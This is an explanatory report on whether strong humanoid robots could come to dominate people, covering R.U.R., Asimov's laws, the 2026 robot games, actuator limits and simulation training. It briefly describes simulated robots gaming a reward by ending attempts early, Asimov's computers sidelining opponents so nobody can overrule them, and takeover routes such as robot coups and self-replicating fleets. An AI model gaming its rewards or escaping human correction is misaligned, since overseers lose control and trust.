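# Would humanoid robots stronger than people come to dominate them?

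## What the question asks and where it came from

A humanoid robot is a machine with a roughly human shape, usually two arms and two legs, built to work in places made for people. In 2026, some humanoid robots outran the fastest humans, and the machines now learn new movements quickly. These advances have renewed a question people have asked for about a century, which is whether a human-shaped machine that is stronger than a person and learns faster will end up in charge.

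The answer depends a good deal on what "stronger" and "in charge" mean. Physical capability covers a body's speed, force, endurance, balance and dexterity (the skilled handling of objects with hands or grippers). Each needs its own measurement, because a robot that wins a sprint may still fail to button a shirt. Cognitive capability covers the ability to perceive, plan, learn, persuade and invent. "Learns faster" is a cognitive claim, although learning a physical skill such as a backflip is quite different from learning to persuade soldiers to surrender.

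Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a machine body. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a safety laboratory named Convergent Robotics, prefer the term "physical AI". Their definition requires at least one actuator (a motor or other part that moves things) and some autonomy. It includes drones, self-driving cars and automated production lines, but excludes systems that act only by getting people to do things for them. So humanoid robots are a small part of the machinery that could exert force on people, and some AI systems might achieve their goals without a body.

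Dominance is the lasting ability to get one's way over others despite their resistance. A robot that pins a man to the floor has overpowered him, but it has not dominated him if he gets up a minute later and has it scrapped.

Dominance can also hold at different scales. Reach and force may be enough to dominate one person in a room. To dominate a society, the dominant party needs people it cannot see to obey it day after day, which requires some control over food, communications, police and courts. If all of humanity were dominated, no outside state would be left to send help. Success at one scale is little evidence of success at the next. For example, an armed robber can control everyone in a bank for ten minutes but lose that control when police arrive from outside.

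### From a strong body to lasting control

People seldom spell out the inference from strength to dominance. Written out, it needs something like five steps:

1. The robot can overpower a person.
2. There are many such robots.
3. The robots can do without human help. The usual word is self-sufficiency: machines power, repair and reproduce themselves without human labour.
4. The robots want control, or someone who directs them wants it.
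5. People cannot undo the result.

Robots could not come to dominate people by this route if any one of these conditions were missing. If the robots could not overpower anyone, people could tip them over and walk away. Ten strong robots would be only a local danger. People could stop a million robots that depended on them for spare parts by cutting off the supply. A million self-sufficient robots would simply be workers if neither they nor a master wanted control. And if robots seized a city but their owner switched them off the same day, they would have caused a disaster without gaining lasting power.

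The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its five steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. With invented numbers, five steps at 50% each give about 3%, while five steps at 90% each give about 59%. So it is only mildly reassuring that five things must go wrong, because the total depends on how likely each one is. The steps also make one another more likely. Robots that build robots increase both their numbers and their self-sufficiency, and a bigger fleet is probably harder to switch off. Someone who estimates each step separately and ignores these links will tend to put the total too low.

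If one link in the chain fails, there may still be other routes to domination, since a gun or a drone can substitute for a strong body. The robots also need to be much less self-sufficient if a person is giving the orders. A general with robot soldiers still needs mechanics and a power station, but he needs the loyalty of far fewer people than a general with human soldiers does.

Recent writers on the subject worry mostly about the later steps. Alt and colleagues discuss robots that build and maintain other robots, coups that no longer depend on willing soldiers, and fleets so spread out that shutting them down could mean going into warehouses, hospitals and private homes one by one. They consider immediate physical harm a real danger but see larger risks elsewhere. Popular writing has a similar emphasis. Gizmodo's *12 Reasons Robots Will Always Have An Advantage Over Humans* lists twelve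 ways in which robots "could come to dominate us", assuming that people do not enhance their own bodies and minds. The list includes mass production, self-replication, advanced intelligence, direct communication between machines, and expendability, but not bodily strength. The article is conjecture and proves nothing about robots, but it is telling that a writer looking for every possible advantage left out the one that a newcomer to the subject would probably name first.

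### R.U.R.

The question is as old as the word "robot", which comes from *R.U.R.*, a play the Czech writer Karel Čapek wrote in 1920. The word is based on the Czech *robota*, meaning drudgery or servitude, and according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, an online guide to the play, Čapek's brother Josef coined it. The play opened in Prague early in 1921 and in New York in 1922.

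*R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Capek, 1923, English stage version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair) is set on an island where a company mass-produces artificial workers. The robots are made of artificial living matter rather than metal. The factory mixes this matter in a kneading trough, a thousand robots to the batch, prepares livers and brains in vats, and spins nerves and veins in a mill. Harry Domin, the general manager, shows a visitor the cheap labouring grade, which he calls "as powerful as a small tractor" and of average intelligence. But the sales case rests on price. A robot costs 150 dollars fully dressed, down from ten thousand fifteen years earlier, does the work of two and a half men, and runs at three-quarters of a cent an hour. The firm's founding engineer once tried making giants twelve feet tall, but their limbs kept snapping off.

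People arm the robots in stages. Workmen in America revolt and smash the robots that are replacing them. Others then give the robots firearms to use against the rebels, governments turn the robots into soldiers, and many wars follow. Ten years into the story, a newspaper reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians in occupied territory, apparently on their commander's orders. In the Czech text at Project Gutenberg, the heroine, Helena, immediately responds that people told the robots to do it. Meanwhile, universities petition for limits on robot production, the shareholders refuse, and governments and manufacturers keep ordering more robots.

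The wish to rule comes from a robot named Radius. Dr. Gall, the company's head of physiology, has given him an unusually good brain, and Helena has put him in the library so that he can read everything. He smashes some statues, refuses to work, and tells her that people are not as strong or as skilful as robots and only give orders. When she offers to put him in charge of other robots, he answers, "I want to be master over people." The English translation added the mention of strength to this speech, where the Czech only has Radius call people less capable (*schopní*). Both texts contain his wish for mastery and the robots' later manifesto, which claims that they are stronger and more intelligent than man.

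The robots' physical strength contributes surprisingly little to their victory, and the same number of ordinary men with the same weapons could have done everything they do. The robots of the world organise, starting at Le Havre, and seize firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships. By the time the managers on the island realise what has happened, the robots have taken the gunboat the managers meant to escape on and turned its guns on the house. The defenders run a current through the garden railing and kill five attackers. The robots then capture the power station, which cuts the current, and one of them comes in through the window and stabs a manager in the back.

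The managers argue over the cause while they wait to die. Gall blames himself. At Helena's request he had altered the temperament of some robots to make them more like people, and he thinks they now know their superiority and hate humans for it. Busman, the business manager, points out that Gall altered only a few hundred, about one in every million. He blames "the number": the company made so many robots to meet demand that they were bound to become the stronger side. (The play's figures are loose. Another manager says the robots outnumber people by at least a thousand to one, which on Busman's figures would leave well under a million people on Earth.) The Czech text gives Gall's side some support, because in it his best altered robot, Damon, was sold to Le Havre, where the revolt begins. Both men could be right, because a few hundred resentful leaders could not have succeeded without the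 millions, who had worked quietly for years before they had leaders.

The robots win but cannot sustain themselves. The managers' last bargaining tool was the manuscript with the formula for making robots, and Domin expected to dictate terms with it within a month. But Helena burnt it that same morning, hoping to close the factory. A year later the robots have mined a billion tons of coal and have nine million spindles running, but their machines turn out shapeless clods instead of new robots. Eight million robots have died in that year, and the rest will wear out within twenty years. Radius offers the last living man, a builder named Alquist, the whole earth in exchange for the secret, but Alquist does not have it.

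The robots had always supplied the factory's labour, so the missing link was knowledge, and they had killed everyone who might have rebuilt it. Their rule therefore cannot last beyond a generation, but that does not save the people in the play. This shows a limit of the chain as a safety argument. A missing link prevents lasting dominance, but it does not prevent a massacre in the first week if its effects take twenty years to appear. It would have protected people only if the robots had understood their dependence in time and cared about it, as Domin and Busman were counting on them to do.

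As a play, *R.U.R.* is poor evidence about machines, and Capek did not intend it as a forecast. Seton Hill University quotes his reply to London critics who had dwelt on the robots, in which he said he was "much more interested in men". The plot supports this, since human customers, shareholders and governments are responsible for the robots' numbers and weapons. The play is still an early and fairly complete statement of the inference that robots stronger than people would come to dominate them. It shows every step on stage, and the robots' physical strength is one of the less important ones.

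### Asimov's laws

The American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov disliked plots in which the robot turns on its maker, so he treated robots as engineered products with built-in safeguards. His story "Runaround" (1942) set out three laws in order of priority. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the first two.

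Asimov's laws would change robots' motives while leaving their strength and numbers the same. They are meant to ensure that a robot never uses its strength against people, whoever gives the order. They would have stopped the events of *R.U.R.* early, because a robot under the first law cannot fire on rioters. This restriction is also the scheme's weakness outside fiction, because a government that wants robot soldiers will not buy robots that refuse to shoot.

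Asimov knew that owners might find the laws inconvenient. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), a research station orders robots with a shortened first law because the normal ones keep dragging staff away from mild radiation. His robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, is appalled, for a reason close to this report's question. She says that robots are physically, and to some extent mentally, superior to people, that any superior being would resent taking orders from its inferiors, and that only the first law keeps robots obedient. Like Capek's Dr. Gall, she assumes without argument that superiority breeds resentment.

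However firmly engineers build them in, the laws also depend on the robot being able to tell what counts as harm and predict what will happen next. Alt and colleagues illustrate how hard this is for real systems with a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. The robot's movement is gentle, and the injury comes afterwards. They consider safe behaviour in a kitchen with a child in it an unsolved problem, since nobody can list every situation in advance. They add that models which recognise a risk in the abstract have still failed to act safely in a concrete scene.

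In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), huge stationary computers with no arms or legs run the world economy. Calvin works out that they have come to interpret the first law as a duty to humanity as a whole. To carry it out, they quietly steer events and ease the people who oppose them out of positions of influence. Nobody can overrule them any longer. Asimov had reached the worry about machine minds rather than machine bodies well before most of the public did.

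## What humanoid robots can physically do

In 2026, humanoid robots surpass people in some physical capabilities but clearly not in others. In August, one ran 100 metres almost a second faster than any human has. In the same week, another won the first robot weightlifting title by lifting 16 kg, which is less than most airlines' weight limit for a checked suitcase.

### Better parts, worse machines

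*Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?* (Riener et al., 2023) is the most thorough comparison of robot bodies with human ones. It compared 27 robots with a reference man 170 cm tall and weighing 70 kg. Each robot needed legs, sensors, arms or somewhere to attach them, and enough power for jobs like opening a door. It also had to be at least half a metre tall, fit through the door, and not fill a room with noise or exhaust. Five of the robots had four legs, so the sample was not limited to humanoids. All 27 existed by 2021, so the comparison is now a few years old.

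Making a robot bigger can make it stronger, so the researchers related each result to the robot's mass, height, power consumption or running time.

Individual robot parts compare well with their human counterparts. Human muscle delivers about 50 watts per kilogram for long periods and 100 to 400 in short bursts. A good electric motor delivers about 312, or twice that with active cooling, and hydraulic cylinders reach 817. Motors turn up to 96% of their energy into motion, compared with about 40% for muscle. Artificial pressure sensors pick up finer detail than a fingertip, and titanium or carbon limbs are stiffer than bone.

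The complete robots did much worse. None matched a person's walking speed once Riener and colleagues took energy use or operating time into account. None ran as fast as a human sprinter or came close to human dexterity. Atlas, then one of the best humanoids, reached 2.5 metres per second, which is slower than an ordinary jogger.

Part of this gap arises because the figures for motors and pistons leave out the battery, pump, gears and cooling system, all of which a free-standing robot has to carry, while the figures for muscle already include its fuel supply. Riener told Swissinfo that the quality of the individual parts had surprised him, and that engineers had apparently not yet managed to assemble them into something that moves better than a person. He also said he expected robots to overtake people in the near future, although two years earlier he had thought it would take forever. Robots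 overtook people at running in a straight line within three years of his prediction.

### The races of 2026

Beijing hosted the first World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2025 and the second in August 2026, when 666 teams brought 2,056 robots. In the table below, the results for both years come from Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, and the human running records come from BGR's *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time* (2026). The half-marathon was a separate race in Beijing each April, and its figures come from Instrumentation.co.za's *Humanoid robots are moving faster* (2026).

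| Event | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s (Usain Bolt) |
| 400 m | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s (Wayde van Niekerk) |
| 1,500 m | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26.00 (Hicham El Guerrouj) |
| Half-marathon | over 2 h 30 min | 50:26 | 57:20 (Jacob Kiplimo) |
| Standing high jump | 0.96 m | 3.40 m | no equivalent event |
| Standing long jump | 1.25 m | 4.83 m | no equivalent event |
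| Weightlifting, heavyweight robots | no event | 16 kg | no equivalent event |

The robots' lead is widest over 1,500 metres, where the winner took 31% less time than the human record. In the other three races, the winners took 10% to 12% less. People slow down over longer distances because muscles tire. Bolt averaged 10.4 metres per second in his 100 metres, and El Guerrouj averaged 7.3 in his 1,500. The winning robots slowed less, from 11.6 over 100 metres to 10.6 over 1,500. A motor can keep up its output until it overheats or the battery runs low, and neither seems to have mattered much in a race of under two and a half minutes.

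Reports disagree on some of the figures. The Global Times (2026) account of the 100-metre final puts the best time of 2025 at "over 12 seconds", which would make the year's progress far less dramatic. The newspaper's own round-up and the Reuters coverage both give 21.50 seconds, so that figure is probably right. Reports also conflict on the opening day. The Indian Express (2026), drawing on Reuters, credits a 9.32-second test run to Lightning, a robot from the smartphone maker Honor. X-Humanoid's *9.32 Seconds* (2026), a press release from the company behind the rival Tiangong Ultra, claims that time for the company's own machines and lists Honor's at 9.42. The 39.7 seconds that some outlets give for the 400 metres came before the final. These discrepancies don't affect the winning time of 8.64 seconds, which Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* also reports.

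### Conditions behind the records

Both robots that beat Bolt's time on the opening day ran straight into a thick mat behind the finish line. Tiangong Ultra then stumbled into the crowd, while Lightning collapsed and left on a stretcher. Three days later, the robot that finished in 8.86 seconds hit the barrier and fell with sparks flying from its waist, according to ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026). Hindustan Times' *What the robots are telling us* (2026) describes another Honor robot losing a leg mid-sprint.

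The fall was partly due to the hall, where the mat stood only several metres past the finish line, according to The Straits Times' *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* A runner at 11.6 metres per second needs about 7 metres to stop even when slowing at one *g*, which is roughly the limit of a shoe's grip. Bolt could hardly have stopped in that space either, though he would probably have slowed, put his hands out and walked away. Dennis Hong, a robotics professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told ETV Bharat that the fall raised harder questions than the record did, namely whether robots can stop safely, notice an unexpected obstacle and carry on after a mistake.

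The half-marathon is better evidence on that point, because the course had corners, slopes and uneven ground, and the winner still averaged 7 metres per second. Reliability had improved too, since only six of 21 robots had finished the year before. But unlike a human runner, the winner followed a pre-mapped track in its own lane, with a support crew behind it in case something broke, as Barez (2026) points out in *AI robots can go rogue*. The winner steered itself, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). About 60% of the robots in the race were remote-controlled.

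That winner was Lightning. Its builders lengthened its legs by 10 cm, to 1.05 metres, before the August games, according to the Indian Express, which cites the Chinese broadcaster CCTV. The record therefore belongs to a machine shaped for racing, and is little evidence of what a future humanoid built for everyday tasks, such as carrying shopping, could do.

The robots' high jumps can't be compared directly with the human record because they were a different feat under different rules. Live Science says robots broke four human records, including the high jump, and Global Times made the same claim for an earlier jump of 2.88 metres. The human record is Javier Sotomayor's 2.45 metres, set in 1993. Hindustan Times points out that Sotomayor took a run-up and went over the bar backwards, while the robot jumped from a standstill. A standing start should make the jump harder, so the difference doesn't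 show that the robot is the worse jumper.

It is also unclear how many of these results the robots achieved without a human operator. Gil (2026), in *The Robots Beat Usain Bolt, Then Met Their Match*, reviewed the competition rules and found that they required autonomy in running, football and table tennis but still allowed remote control in weightlifting, kickboxing and jumping. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that nearly every sports event required full autonomy, apart from some hurdles races. Gil's account fits better with a figure from Huawei, a partner of the games, which said that a little over 40% of all events required it. Either way, the robots relied less on people than in 2025, when, according to The Diplomat's *From Spectacle to Substance* (2025), handlers ran behind the sprinting robots to keep them upright and operators controlled the boxing robots remotely.

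The 4×100-metre relay shows how narrow the sprinting ability is. Only one team finished, in 4 minutes 11 seconds, while a single Tiangong Ultra had covered the same distance in 38 seconds. The relay robots also had to hand over a baton and avoid running into each other on a track 2.1 metres wide.

### Torque and lifting

Lifting depends on torque, the twisting force that a motor applies at a joint. Holding a 16 kg weight half a metre in front of the body takes about 78 newton-metres at the shoulders, not counting the weight of the arms. Electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, so engineers put gears between the motor and the joint to trade speed for torque. Gears and bigger motors both add weight, which every joint below them has to carry.

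The 16 kg lift won the heavyweight class (Global Times, 2026). *Chinese humanoid robot team wins first weightlifting title after lifting 16kg* (TechNode, 2026) reports that the robot started at 15 kg. This is ordinary by human standards. Riener and colleagues cite Swiss guidance that lets workers carry 10 to 25 kg, depending on age and sex. Elite weightlifters raise more than 200 kg overhead. But 16 kg was the winning lift at one new contest, not the most that any humanoid can lift.

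The robots did better at pulling than at lifting, because a robot can lean its whole body into a rope, whereas its hand limits how much it can hold. Two-robot teams also competed at tug-of-war, and an engineer from the team that won the weightlifting said that one of its robots could pull with about 500 newtons in the laboratory, roughly three times the weight of the 16 kg load. For the tug-of-war, the team fitted a high-torque hand and a vest that also served as ballast.

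Manufacturers report payloads in the same modest range. Ding Gang, who heads motion control at X-Humanoid, talks of robots handling objects of 10 to 20 kg in factories and on building sites. He also said, "If it can lift 15 kilograms, it can lift 20", but this is a prediction, not a measurement. Among the older robots in the 2023 comparison, Atlas carried 5 kg boxes and Toro, a German research robot, carried 10 kg. Handle could carry 45 kg, but only while rolling on wheels.

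### Heat, batteries and running time

A motor's torque is proportional to its electric current, but the heat in its windings is proportional to the square of the current, so doubling the torque quadruples the heat. A robot can therefore be much stronger for a few seconds than for an hour, and it may overheat while standing still with a heavy box. Brakes that lock the joints would help it hold the box but would add weight. A liquid-cooling system adapted from smartphone technology kept Lightning's critical parts near 60°C during the half-marathon.

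Energy is the more stubborn problem. Petrol holds about 20 times as much usable energy per kilogram as a good battery, even after the losses in an engine, but nobody wants exhaust fumes in a kitchen. Walking robots also waste much of the energy they carry. Engineers measure this with the cost of transport:

cost of transport = power ÷ (mass × gravity × speed)

Cost of transport measures the energy used to move each kilogram of a body or machine a given distance, so a lower number means more efficient movement. Riener and colleagues give 0.38 to 0.47 for a person, and between 0.7 and 2 for the four humanoids and walking machines with published figures. Those robots therefore used roughly one and a half to five times as much energy as a human of the same weight would over the same distance. Tendons explain some of the difference, because they store energy when the foot lands and return it at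 push-off, and most humanoids have nothing similar. The robots are old, and newer ones may well do better.

Running times have grown. Atlas could run for about an hour in 2021. Digit, a warehouse robot from Agility Robotics, was rated for three hours of light work or an hour and a half of heavy work. The newest figure, reported in TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026), is up to eight hours on a charge for an industrial robot that is 1.74 metres tall and weighs 59.3 kg. That would cover a full shift, but the figure comes from the robot's Chinese maker, UBTech, and Digit's example suggests that heavy work could shorten the time severely.

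Swapping batteries gets around the limit. The Walker S3 has two and can keep running while someone replaces one of them, and crews at the half-marathon changed batteries in about ten seconds. Thubron's *China's humanoid robot walks for 66 miles, setting a new world record* describes how A2, a robot from the Chinese company AgiBot, used battery swaps to walk 106.3 km to Shanghai over three days in November 2025. That works out to an average of about 1.5 km an hour. AgiBot did not say how many batteries the robot used, and its promotional film shows a small team following it. With fresh batteries, a humanoid can outlast any human walker, because people eventually have to sleep. But its endurance then depends on whoever charges and delivers the batteries.

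### Balance and hands

Unlike a crane, which has a wide base, a humanoid stands on two feet. It stays upright only if it can keep them under its weight or move one quickly enough to catch itself, and a load held out in front pulls it forward. Outside forces also make balancing harder. Ding considers tug-of-war more difficult than weightlifting because the upper body takes a heavy pull while the legs have to resist it. His team made the upper body sense the direction of the pull and the lower body move against it. Moving faster makes balancing harder too, since each foot lands with more force and there is less time to correct.

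Robots remain furthest behind humans in what their hands can do. A human hand has about 27 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). A surgeon's hand can place an instrument to within a millimetre and can also squeeze with more than 480 newtons of force. The hand of iCub, one of the most agile that Riener and colleagues found on a complete humanoid, had nine degrees of freedom. Laboratory hands on fixed stands had up to 20, but robotic hands generally offered either precision or power, not both. Soft things such as cloth and cable are especially hard for robots to handle because they change shape when touched.

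Hindustan Times' *Before They Can Rule the World* reports that at the first games, one robot took over 17 minutes to throw away nine pieces of rubbish in a mock hotel room, and another needed nearly five minutes to fetch three boxes of medicine. In 2026 the organisers added eight contests that tested only hand skills, including opening bottles, connecting cables and picking up beans with tweezers. In the contests that imitated real jobs, a remote-controlled robot generally got half the credit of one that worked by itself.

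Robots from the Chinese company Galbot won the household, restaurant and shop contests without remote control, and the household run lasted more than 20 minutes. Galbot's founder, Wang He, told Global Times that success rates may drop when robots meet objects or rooms they have not trained on. Robots would meet many of both in real homes. Better hardware would solve only part of this problem, because a robot also has to recognize what it is holding and predict what will happen when it lets go.

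### Older machines are stronger

People have long lived alongside machines far stronger than themselves. Cranes lift loads that no crowd could move, and car factories installed robot arms for heavy lifting decades before any humanoid could climb stairs. Machines have outrun people for even longer, and The Diplomat criticises robot sprinting because anything on wheels does it better. Machines that can stay in one place have also long been precise. The da Vinci surgical robot, which a surgeon operates remotely, matches human accuracy of about a millimetre, but it weighs 545 kg.

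Most machines stronger than people need a special setting, such as a cage for an industrial arm or a road for a car, so people can usually stay safe by keeping out of the way. Humanoids are built with much less strength so that they can go through ordinary doors and up ordinary stairs. The Walker S3 weighs less than the average man, and its lifting power is unremarkable for a machine or a person. But a machine with roughly human strength, and in a few cases more than human speed, can now enter the rooms where people live and work.

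## How fast robots learn skills and how fast they multiply

A humanoid can now learn to walk in 15 minutes and to sprint in 15 hours, and its makers can copy the skill to every other robot of the same build almost immediately. Humanoids learn to use their hands much more slowly. Their number can grow only as fast as factories build them.

### Practice in simulation

Engineers do most of a robot's training in computer simulation, because falls break real robots and real robots can practise only in real time. They use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used this method and a single gaming graphics card to teach two commercial humanoids to walk (*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*).

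Engineers start with a simulated body that has the same limbs, masses and motors as the real robot. A neural network controls it. Many times a second, the network takes in a commanded speed and sensor readings, such as joint angles and the tilt of the torso, and outputs a target angle for every joint. At first the movements are more or less random and the body falls over.

Thousands of copies of this body then practise in parallel. They all run the same network, with small random variations in what they try, and the training program scores every moment with a reward. In the version by Seo and colleagues, a copy gains points for moving at the commanded speed and staying up, and loses them for leaning, crossing its feet or moving jerkily. The attempt ends if anything except a foot touches the ground. The program keeps adjusting the network so that movements that scored well become more likely.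 Older methods often had more than 20 reward terms, which made them hard to tune, while Seo and colleagues needed fewer than ten.

No simulator reproduces friction, motors and impacts exactly, so a network trained in a single, unvarying simulation tends to fail in the real world. Engineers therefore vary the simulated physics during training, hoping that real conditions fall somewhere within the range. Seo and colleagues randomly changed the robot's mass, the grip of the floor, the response of the motors and the delay before a command took effect, and they shoved the simulated robots every few seconds.

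Varying the physics in one simulator may not be enough to make a skill work outside it. In *PolySim* (2025), a movement learned in one simulator with varied physics worked in only 10% of attempts in a different simulator. The success rate was still 10% after training in two simulators, but rose to 100% after training in three.

Finally, engineers load the network into the real robot, usually with no further training. The first attempt often reveals an error in the simulator, so they correct it and train again. A 15-minute training run is valuable mainly because a team can repeat this process many times in a day.

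### How much practice that is

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Push the Limit*, trained a 1.8-metre humanoid to sprint and take corners. They ran 4,096 simulated robots on each of eight graphics cards for 10,000 rounds of training, with the network making 50 decisions a second. If each robot made 24 decisions per round, which is a common setting, the practice adds up as follows:

- Number of copies: 8 × 4,096 = 32,768
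- Practice per copy: 10,000 × 24 ÷ 50 = 4,800 seconds, or 80 minutes
- Total practice: 32,768 × 80 minutes ≈ 43,700 hours, or about five years without a break

The run took about 15 hours, so the robots gained experience nearly 3,000 times faster than one robot could have done in real time.

Robots can learn a skill in less time than people because simulation gives them many more hours of practice, though they learn much less from each hour. A person doesn't need five years of non-stop running to learn to sprint. This approach works for anything a computer can simulate accurately and without much computing power, but it helps much less with tasks like mending an unfamiliar pump.

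Practice can't overcome the limits of the robot's body either. A lightened version of the robot ran 100 metres on a real track in 14 seconds, with its hip and knee motors at about 99% of their maximum torque. In simulation, the robot recovered from every shove when running at 5.5 metres per second. At 6.5 metres per second, it recovered from only 56% of backward shoves and 72% of sideways ones, because it had little torque in reserve.

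### The runner with its hands up

Engineers choose what to reward, but a robot may learn to earn the reward in a way they did not expect. Huang and colleagues added a style score that rewarded their robot for moving like a person. When that score could fall below zero, the simulated robots learned to end their attempts early, which stopped the penalties from piling up. In another version, robots that should have turned on the spot mostly stood still, because standing earned about the same style score as turning.

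In a more famous example, from the Beijing games of August 2026, a smaller robot from X-Humanoid called Tien Kung Omni won its 400-metre class with its hands held near its face. Viewers compared it to a shy person hiding. Han Gang, who works on motion control at the company, told Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) that his team had planned a human-style arm swing, but the robot settled into the raised-hands posture during simulated training. Swinging the arms fast heats the shoulder joints and uses energy, which could have kept the robot from sustaining its speed for the full distance. According to World Journal's *「嬌羞捂臉」中國小型款機器人跑姿萌翻全網*, the team set targets such as speed and body heat and left the running style to the training.

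This is the developer's own account, but it is believable. Huang and colleagues found that at very high speeds their robot also drifted away from the human movements it had copied, towards a crouch and an exaggerated arm swing. A reward that penalises heat will favour movements that produce less of it, which is enough to explain the posture without assuming, as Han said, that the robot "feels that this is more comfortable".

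### Learning from demonstrations

Clothes, cables and food are much harder to simulate than a running track, so engineers rely more on human demonstrations to train robots to work with their hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's description of the method. A person controls the robot, either by moving a matching robot or by wearing a headset, and repeats a task of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. A neural network then learns to produce similar movements when the robot's cameras show similar scenes.

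A network trained this way on towels can fold towels. To handle many tasks with one network, companies are building robot foundation models, which are large networks trained on varied data to turn images and instructions into movements. Researchers usually call them vision-language-action models. The companies hope these models will combine skills they have already learned to do new jobs, much as a language model can write a sentence that nobody has written before.

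The American company Physical Intelligence has published a series of these models. *π0.5* (2025) describes one designed to work in homes that were not in its training data. In November 2025, the company added reinforcement learning on real tasks, so that the robots could improve through their own attempts as well as by imitating people.

*π0.7* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) reports that the company's next model can follow instructions in unfamiliar surroundings, work an espresso machine and transfer a skill to a different robot. In the transfer test, according to ForkLog's *Former Google engineers unveil AI for robots with untrained skills*, the model folded T-shirts with a robot arm for which the company had no laundry data. The company compared the result to the work of people with hundreds of hours of experience steering robots remotely.

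The company's researchers are cautious about their results. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain* reports that they wrote of "early signs" and "initial demonstrations" in their paper. Sergey Levine, one of the researchers, said progress had been faster than he expected a couple of years ago, but he would not guess when such a system might be ready for real-world use.

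Robots look less capable on benchmarks than in demonstrations. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5 on tasks absent from its training and found an average success rate of 24%. The model managed to close a microwave and put rubbish in a bin, but failed to close a laptop lid or put an umbrella in a stand. Its results on familiar tasks also varied widely. It took meat off a grill every time, put groceries in a cupboard 28% of the time and never placed the cups correctly. The tasks were probably simulated, since their names match those in a well-known simulated benchmark.

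*WorldLeague* (2026) tested 13 AI systems on 60 simulated robot tasks and counted a success only when the system reached the full goal without breaking any constraint. The best system, Claude Fable 5.2, succeeded on 13 tasks and scored 28.58 out of 100 with partial credit.

Neither benchmark shows how good the newest robots are. π0.5 dates from April 2025, and a model trained on real camera images may do worse in a simulated room than in a real one. But companies choose which tasks to show in their announcements. If today's models can do some new tasks well but nobody can tell in advance which ones, that could explain both the low scores and the folded T-shirts, and robots using these models would still need a person nearby.

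### Whether robots can learn dexterity without touch

Brooks doubts that more of the same training will solve the problem. He led a robotics group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for years, and his companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots. In 2025, before π0.7 appeared, he called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades.

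Robot companies hope to repeat the success of networks that learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text from huge amounts of data, apparently with little human guidance. Brooks points out that in each case engineers had first put the data into a form that kept the important information. Speech systems, for example, use signal processing that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. People have no comparable way to record, store or replay touch, so he argues that companies such as Tesla and Figure, which train their humanoids on videos of people's hands, leave out much of what the hands are doing.

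A human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors in its hairless skin, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense force and stretch. Brooks also thinks robots are learning the wrong kind of thing. Reinforcement learning usually produces a direct link from current sensor readings to the robot's next action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go.

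He illustrates the importance of touch with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she fumbles, drops matches and takes four times as long. The demonstration involves only one person. She still lit the match, using her eyes and the sense of force in her muscles, so fingertip touch made the task quicker and surer but was not strictly necessary. However, she had spent a lifetime learning to handle things with working fingertips, which no robot has done.

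Damon Binder (2026) makes several points that count against Brooks without naming him. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* observes that robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers already fold laundry and assemble boxes. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers on a cable, and people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Robots also need not use human tools, since a factory can bolt a drill onto a robot's arm.

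The laundry example is weaker than it looks because towels and T-shirts suit current methods. As Holson had already explained, a robot can fold them by pinching and pulling, can see whether it has a grip, and can be off by a centimeter or more without spoiling the result. He and Brooks would be more impressed by a robot that buttoned a shirt or cleaned peanut butter off its own hand. The prostheses are better evidence that crude hands can do skilled work, but a human mind was controlling them. Binder's argument assumes that AI will one day match that mind. Brooks is talking about today's robots and training methods, so both could be right.

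Brooks also has an interest in the outcome, because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why it doesn't make humanoids. His one testable prediction is that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. An executive at the robot maker UBTech told Global Times (2026) that robots were already working on production lines on a small scale, but he did not claim they were paying for themselves.

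If Brooks is wrong about the timing, it will most likely be because someone finds a way to collect touch data. He describes an MIT experiment in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed alongside it. The robot hand has touch sensors and follows the wearer's fingers, and the wearer feels some of the force on the robot hand's joints.

### Copying a skill

Robots can share a skill by copying a file, whereas each person who wants to weld has to learn separately. The network that controls the sprinter trained by Huang and colleagues consists of 471,970 numbers, which would take up less than 2 megabytes, about as much as a photograph on a phone. Once one robot of that build can sprint, all the others can use the same file without repeating the five years of practice.

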